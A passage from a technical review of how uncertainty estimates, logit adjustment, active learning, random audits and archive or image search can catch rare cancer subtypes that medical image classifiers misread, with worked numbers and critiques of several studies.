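Logit adjustment changes the raw scores $z_k$. In its simplest form, it needs no new training and subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training images, $\pi_k = n_k/N$:

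$$z'_k = z_k - \log \pi_k$$

This is the same as dividing each softmax score by the class's share of the training data and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so it resembles the prevalence adjustment in the conformal experiments on plants. The table shows the effect of this calculation on three images when the rare class makes up 1% of the training data.

| Rare-class score before | Rare-class score after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
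|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The second image goes from a confident common diagnosis to maximum uncertainty, so a flag based on entropy would now catch it. The third image switches to a confident rare diagnosis. If the original scores were well calibrated, only 10% of images like the third one show the rare cancer, despite the new score of 0.92. The adjusted scores would be correct in a clinic where both classes were equally common. In an ordinary clinic they cause more false alarms, as does a network trained with resampling or strong weights.

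These corrections can recover information that the network's features already hold but its original scores do not use. PRISM2's score for naming breast cancers could have risen from 0.519 to 0.731 with the best weight for each class. This is an upper limit, because the developers chose the weights on the test cases.

The corrections cannot add variety, because the set of different images stays the same. If 10% of a tumour type's cases show a particular growth pattern, a training set of 12 cases has a 28% chance of containing none with that pattern. Repeating the 12 images a thousand times does not add it. A large network may also memorise the images, so that its loss on each is close to 0 and multiplying that loss by 500 has little effect. If a subtype is absent from the training set, $n_k$ is 0 and there is nothing to draw, weight or adjust.

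In the childhood cancer experiment, going from one to five slides per subtype raised the best balanced accuracy from 0.442 to 0.543, but going from five to ten raised it only to 0.551. Several subtypes had at most five different training slides, so He and colleagues repeated slides to reach ten. They attribute the small gain to these repeats.

### Uncertainty on rare findings in chest X-rays

Better training could also make uncertainty scores more useful for rare classes. In September 2026, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays in *Med-AR*, so their evidence on cancer is indirect, like that from the earlier X-ray benchmarks.

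They compared two ways to pretrain a network before it learns to classify. Their baseline, Med-CLIP, learns to match each X-ray with suitable reports. The two Med-AR networks learn by generating reports and descriptions of image regions word by word, with a text generator of 2 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained all three networks with mild reweighting, which gives a positive example of a finding with frequency $\rho$ the weight $e^{1-\rho}$, at most about 2.7.

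To judge uncertainty, the researchers sorted the predictions by confidence. Let $r(c)$ be the error rate among the most confident fraction $c$ of predictions, and $r^*(c)$ the error rate if every wrong prediction had lower confidence than every right one. The excess area under the risk–coverage curve is

$$\int_0^1 \bigl(r(c) - r^*(c)\bigr)\,dc$$

Lower values are better, and 0 means perfect ordering. The table gives the results for the rarest third of findings in each dataset. AUPRC measures how well a network recognises the findings, and higher values are better.

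| Dataset | AUPRC: Med-CLIP, Med-AR 2B, Med-AR 8B | Excess area: Med-CLIP, Med-AR 2B, Med-AR 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.103, 0.119, 0.144 | 0.038, 0.028, 0.027 |
| CheXpert | 0.092, 0.083, 0.115 | 0.040, 0.018, 0.031 |
| PadChest | 0.476, 0.507, 0.494 | 0.198, 0.153, 0.107 |
| Company's own | 0.190, 0.169, 0.164 | 0.002, 0.013, 0.022 |

The network that recognised rare findings best did not always order its errors best. On CheXpert, the smaller Med-AR network had the worst recognition of the three (lowest AUPRC) but the best ordering of errors (lowest excess area). Improving recognition of a rare class therefore does not necessarily improve the flags.

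The excess area was also lower for rare findings than for common ones. With Med-CLIP on MIMIC-CXR, it was 0.038 for the rarest third and 0.365 for the most common third. This does not mean that uncertainty works better on rare findings, because images without the finding can dominate the error rate, as Prabhu and colleagues caution. Each of the rarest MIMIC-CXR findings appears in fewer than 0.73% of the training images. If the test images are similar, a classifier that never reported such a finding would be wrong on at most 0.73% of them. Even if its confidence ranked the images at random, its excess area would be about 0.007, lower than that of all three real networks, although it would miss every patient with the finding. The same holds for CheXpert and PadChest.

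An uncertainty measure for rare classes should therefore count only patients who have the disease. One example is the share of missed cases that a flag catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. The excess area does not measure this, so Med-AR does not show whether its flags protect patients with rare findings.

### Labelling the most uncertain images first

Uncertainty can also guide data collection. In active learning, a network trains on a small labelled set and scores a large pool of unlabelled images. Experts label the images with the highest uncertainty, the network trains again with the new labels, and the cycle repeats. The network should learn more from these images than from ones it already classifies easily.

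Sivaroopan, Watawana and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness Enables Efficient Labeling for Cancer Subtyping in Digital Pathology*, tried this on 100,000 patches of colorectal tissue. Their network gives each of $K$ classes an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is 0 or more, and computes its uncertainty as

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k (e_k + 1)}$$

With nine classes, $u$ is 1 when there is no evidence for any class and 0.09 when the total evidence is 91. Unlike softmax scores, evidence can be low for every class at once. But the formula uses only the total, so strong evidence for a wrong class also gives low uncertainty.

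The researchers labelled a random 1% of the patches, then added the most uncertain 1% in each round until they reached 10%. With 3% of the labels, the network's accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 96.6% for the leading earlier method, which used all the labels. The same network reached 94.4% with 3% of the labels chosen at random. Accuracy peaked at 97.0% with 9% of the labels and fell to 96.4% with 10%. That drop is larger than the network's peak lead over the earlier method, so the claim to have surpassed it is weak. The evidence that choosing uncertain patches reduces the number of labels needed is more convincing, because they gave better results than random ones in every round of this comparison.

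Only one of the experiment's nine classes is a tumour, ordinary colorectal adenocarcinoma. The others are fat, empty background, debris, lymphocytes, mucus, muscle, normal lining and the connective tissue around a tumour. So despite the title, the experiment did not test cancer subtypes, rare or otherwise. The first random sample of 1,000 patches would contain many examples of all nine classes, whereas a subtype that makes up 1 in 1,000 patches would have a 37% chance of being absent from it.

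In an earlier version of the work, *Contrastive Deep Encoding Enables Uncertainty-Aware Machine-Learning-Assisted Histopathology*, Sivaroopan, Jayanga and colleagues (2023) mapped the network's features after training with 1% and with 100% of the labels. With all the labels, most wrong predictions had high uncertainty, but with 1%, the features of normal lining and tumour overlapped heavily and some wrong predictions had low uncertainty. This suggests that uncertainty is less reliable when labels are few, which is when active learning depends on it most.

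### Subtypes that active learning never selects

If the network confidently misclassifies a subtype, that subtype never reaches the top of the list, so experts never label it. Suppose a pool of 100,000 patches contains 100 of a rare subtype, and the network is uncertain about 10 of them but confidently labels the other 90 as lymphocytes. Labelling the 10 may help, because the network could become less certain about similar patches among the 90 and select some of them in the next round. But if the 10 show solid nests of tumour and the 90 show scattered single cells, the network may stay confident about the 90 in every round. An ensemble does not solve this if its networks give the same wrong answer, as they probably did on lobular cancer.

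Random audits don't depend on the network's confidence. A laboratory draws some of the unflagged cases at random and has a pathologist check them. If a subtype makes up a share $p$ of these cases, an audit of $m$ cases includes at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

For a subtype found in 1 of 1,000 cases, an audit of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including one, and an audit of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Audits are therefore a slow way to collect examples, but they can reveal a blind spot. They also give an unbiased estimate of the overall rate of unflagged errors. If 300 audited cases contain no error, the true rate is probably below 1%. Even so, misreading every case of the 1-in-1,000 subtype would add only 0.1 percentage points to that rate.

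While pathologists still read all the slides, laboratories can audit the classifier on every case with little extra work by comparing its output with the final report. This stops working once they rely on the classifier to clear slides, so the best time to look for blind spots is before then. The reports can also be wrong; PanCAM, for example, found metastases that pathologists had missed.

Searching archived diagnoses is much faster for a subtype that already has a name. Every pathology report contains a diagnosis, so a laboratory can look up all its past cases of metaplastic carcinoma, including those a classifier would confidently misread. The search fails if the old reports used other names. For example, the children's brain tumours with *PLAGL1* changes had been given many different diagnoses until researchers pooled the unmatched cases.

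Searching by image can help where names are unreliable. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a pathologist mark a region on a slide and retrieve past cases that look similar, along with their diagnoses. The team tested it on 137 cases in 12 categories, using each case in turn to search the others. The macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and weights each class equally, ranged from 69.0% to 76.6% depending on the foundation model. This score covered only the five categories with at least ten cases, so it doesn't measure performance on the seven rarest. Image search can also miss the same tumours as the classifier, because a tumour whose features resemble those of lymphocytes will mostly retrieve lymphocytes.

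Some of the examples these searches find should go into a separate test set for the subtype, even though they could help with training. A classifier has to recognise 59 out of 59 cases before its developers can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is above 95%. With 20 cases, they can detect a serious failure but cannot rule out a moderate one. The test set should also include cases from the archive that no flag selected. Otherwise it would contain mostly cases with high uncertainty and leave out the classifier's confident errors.

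### When the data will not arrive in time

Uncertainty flags matter most when collecting enough cases would take longer than patients can wait. Suppose a cancer affects ten people a year in a country, and a classifier gets half of their cases wrong. Collecting 100 cases would take ten years, and the classifier would get 50 of them wrong in that time. A flag that caught only 40% of these errors would send 20 of the misclassified cases to a doctor.

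Developers can retrain before they have all 100 examples. In He and colleagues' experiments, the first few slides brought the largest gains. LabMedica's *Plug-and-Play AI Pathology System Classifies Multiple Cancers from Few Slides* describes PRET, a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that recognises several tumour types from a few annotated slides without further training. A hospital could add a new subtype to such a system soon after seeing the first cases, but would still need flags for tumours that look different from those cases.

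Uncertainty flags are also the only protection against a tumour type that nobody has described, because an archive search must start from a name or an example. Developers can combine flags with broad training data, as Wang and colleagues did in UPATHLN.

The laboratory can turn flagged rare cases into training data with almost no extra work by storing each slide with its diagnosis, which a doctor has to make anyway. These examples will mainly be cases on which the classifier's uncertainty is high, so the laboratory still needs audits and archive searches to find the rare cases that the classifier doesn't flag.
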